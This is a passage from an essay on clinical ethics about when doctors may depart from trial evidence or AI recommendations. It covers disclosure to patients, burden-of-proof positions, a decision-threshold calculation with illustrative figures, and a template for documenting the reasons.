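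*Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, a study of lung scans, cites research showing that patients want to know about AI use and to consent to it, but notes that hospitals have no standard template for reporting it to them. Disclosure can also protect doctors. In the experiment described in *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, 376 participants rated how far they agreed that a patient who suffered a surgical complication would be justified in suing. The median rating was no more than 20 out of 100 whether the surgeon, a junior doctor or an AI had mentioned the complication beforehand, but much higher when nobody had.

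That experiment concerned a known risk of surgery, so it only suggests how people would react if a clinician did not disclose a model's warning. The clinician also has to have a real conversation with the patient, because a form listing every possible disagreement between sources would give the hospital a signature but would not help the patient choose.

### Should the burden of proof be equal?

A burden of proof determines how sure a doctor must be before departing from a trial or from an AI. Three positions are possible.

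Some people would require more evidence for departing from the trial than for departing from the AI. Random assignment protects the trial's result from confounding, while a model may have learned from biased records. A drug's measured effect may also transfer to new hospitals more reliably than an AI's performance. Blackman and Veerapen think transparent testing can reveal this weakness, however.

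Others would require more evidence for departing from the AI. Studies suggest that people who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so a stricter rule could prevent mistakes. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, argue that doctors have freedom of judgement only because it serves patients. They say a doctor has no right to ignore an AI if research shows that doctors make better decisions for patients with its help. But they distinguish ignoring the AI from rejecting its advice. A doctor may reject the advice, and sometimes must, when there are arguments that it is not best for this patient.

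A strong presumption in favour of following AI has its own risks. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* (Drabiak, 2022) describes the worry that doctors who always follow AI could lose the skill to notice its errors and stop discovering better treatments. It also reports that IBM's Watson, a system for cancer care, made incorrect recommendations because of faulty training data. A rule that made it hard for doctors to depart from Watson's recommendations would have spread those mistakes.

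The third position is that the burden should be equal, because a patient's death is equally bad whether it results from wrongly trusting the trial or wrongly trusting the model. Funer and Wiesing's account fits this view. They hold that doctors may, and even must, depart from general guidelines when doing so serves the individual patient better, and they set the same condition for rejecting an AI's advice.

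An equal burden still leaves the doctor needing different amounts of confidence in different cases. Let G be the gain if departing from the usual treatment is right, and L the loss if it is wrong. Departing is worthwhile when the probability that it is right exceeds

L / (L + G)

If the model is right, withholding the drug prevents 4 deaths per hundred patients. If the trial is right, withholding it causes 5. The doctor should therefore be at least 5/9, or 56%, sure of the model before withholding the drug. The threshold changes if the doctor can correct a mistake:

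| Situation | Loss if withholding is wrong | Gain if withholding is right | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither choice is reversible | 5 deaths | 4 deaths | 56% |
| The doctor can start the drug later, which avoids most of the loss | 1 death | 4 deaths | 20% |
| The doctor can stop the drug at the first sign of harm, which avoids most of the harm | 5 deaths | 1 death | 83% |

Severity affects the threshold for departing only if one mistake is worse than the other. If a wrong departure could kill the patient and wrongly staying with the usual treatment would cause a week of nausea, the doctor needs to be almost certain before departing. If both mistakes could kill, the threshold stays near 50% certainty, but it is worth spending much more time checking, repeating tests and asking colleagues.

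How confident the doctor can be depends on how well the model has been tested. In the earlier calculation that combined the trial's average with the model's prediction, the chance that the drug harms patients like this one was only 12% with an imprecise model, but 77% with a precise and unbiased one. Only the second figure exceeds the 56% threshold. A doctor who demanded 90% certainty before departing from any trial would still prescribe the drug in the second case, and the expected result would be about 1.2 more deaths per hundred such patients than if the doctor withheld it.

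The best argument for a strict threshold for departures is that doctors misjudge their own confidence. A hospital could reasonably set a stricter threshold for following a new model until it has tested the model on its own patients. But the threshold should depend on that model's record, and the presumption in favour of a trial should likewise depend on the trial's quality and relevance. Clinicians should not give a small trial that excluded patients like theirs a stronger presumption than a model that researchers have tested in several large trials.

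Trial evidence and AI recommendations should be held to the same standard, though trials will often meet it more easily. A large trial in similar patients has already provided strong evidence for the treatment it tested, and most models have not yet provided comparable evidence against that treatment. If the AI and a relevant trial support the same treatment, a doctor needs an especially good reason to do something else, such as a severe allergy or the patient's refusal.

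### A record of the reasons

A written justification shows what the doctor knew before anyone could know the outcome. It should be short enough to write during an ordinary working day, and record:

- what the model recommended, with its version and the time
- what the relevant trial or guideline supports, and whether it covered patients like this one
- what the doctor intended to do before seeing the model's advice
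- the specific fact or fault that decided the matter, and how the doctor checked it
- the likely benefits and harms of each option, and the main uncertainty
- what the doctor told the patient, and what the patient wanted
- who gave a second opinion, and whether they already knew the doctor's view
- when the doctor will review the decision, and what result would change it.

For the fourth doctor, who prescribed the drug, the note might read:

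> The model (version 3.2, 10:15) advises against the drug, predicting 4 extra deaths per 100 patients. A large trial supports the drug, with 15% of patients dying with it and 20% without it. I planned to prescribe it. The model used another patient's kidney result. The lab confirms the mix-up, and the correct result is normal. The trial included patients like her. I explained this to her, along with the expected benefit and the risk of nausea, and she wants the drug. I will repeat the kidney test in 48 hours and stop the drug if her kidney function falls by a quarter.

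A doctor who follows unusual AI advice should write the same kind of note, but explain why they trusted the model rather than why they rejected it. Neither "the AI recommended it" nor "clinical judgement" would be enough, because another doctor could not check either. In an emergency, the doctor may only have time to write two lines, and can complete the note afterwards, marking which parts were added later.
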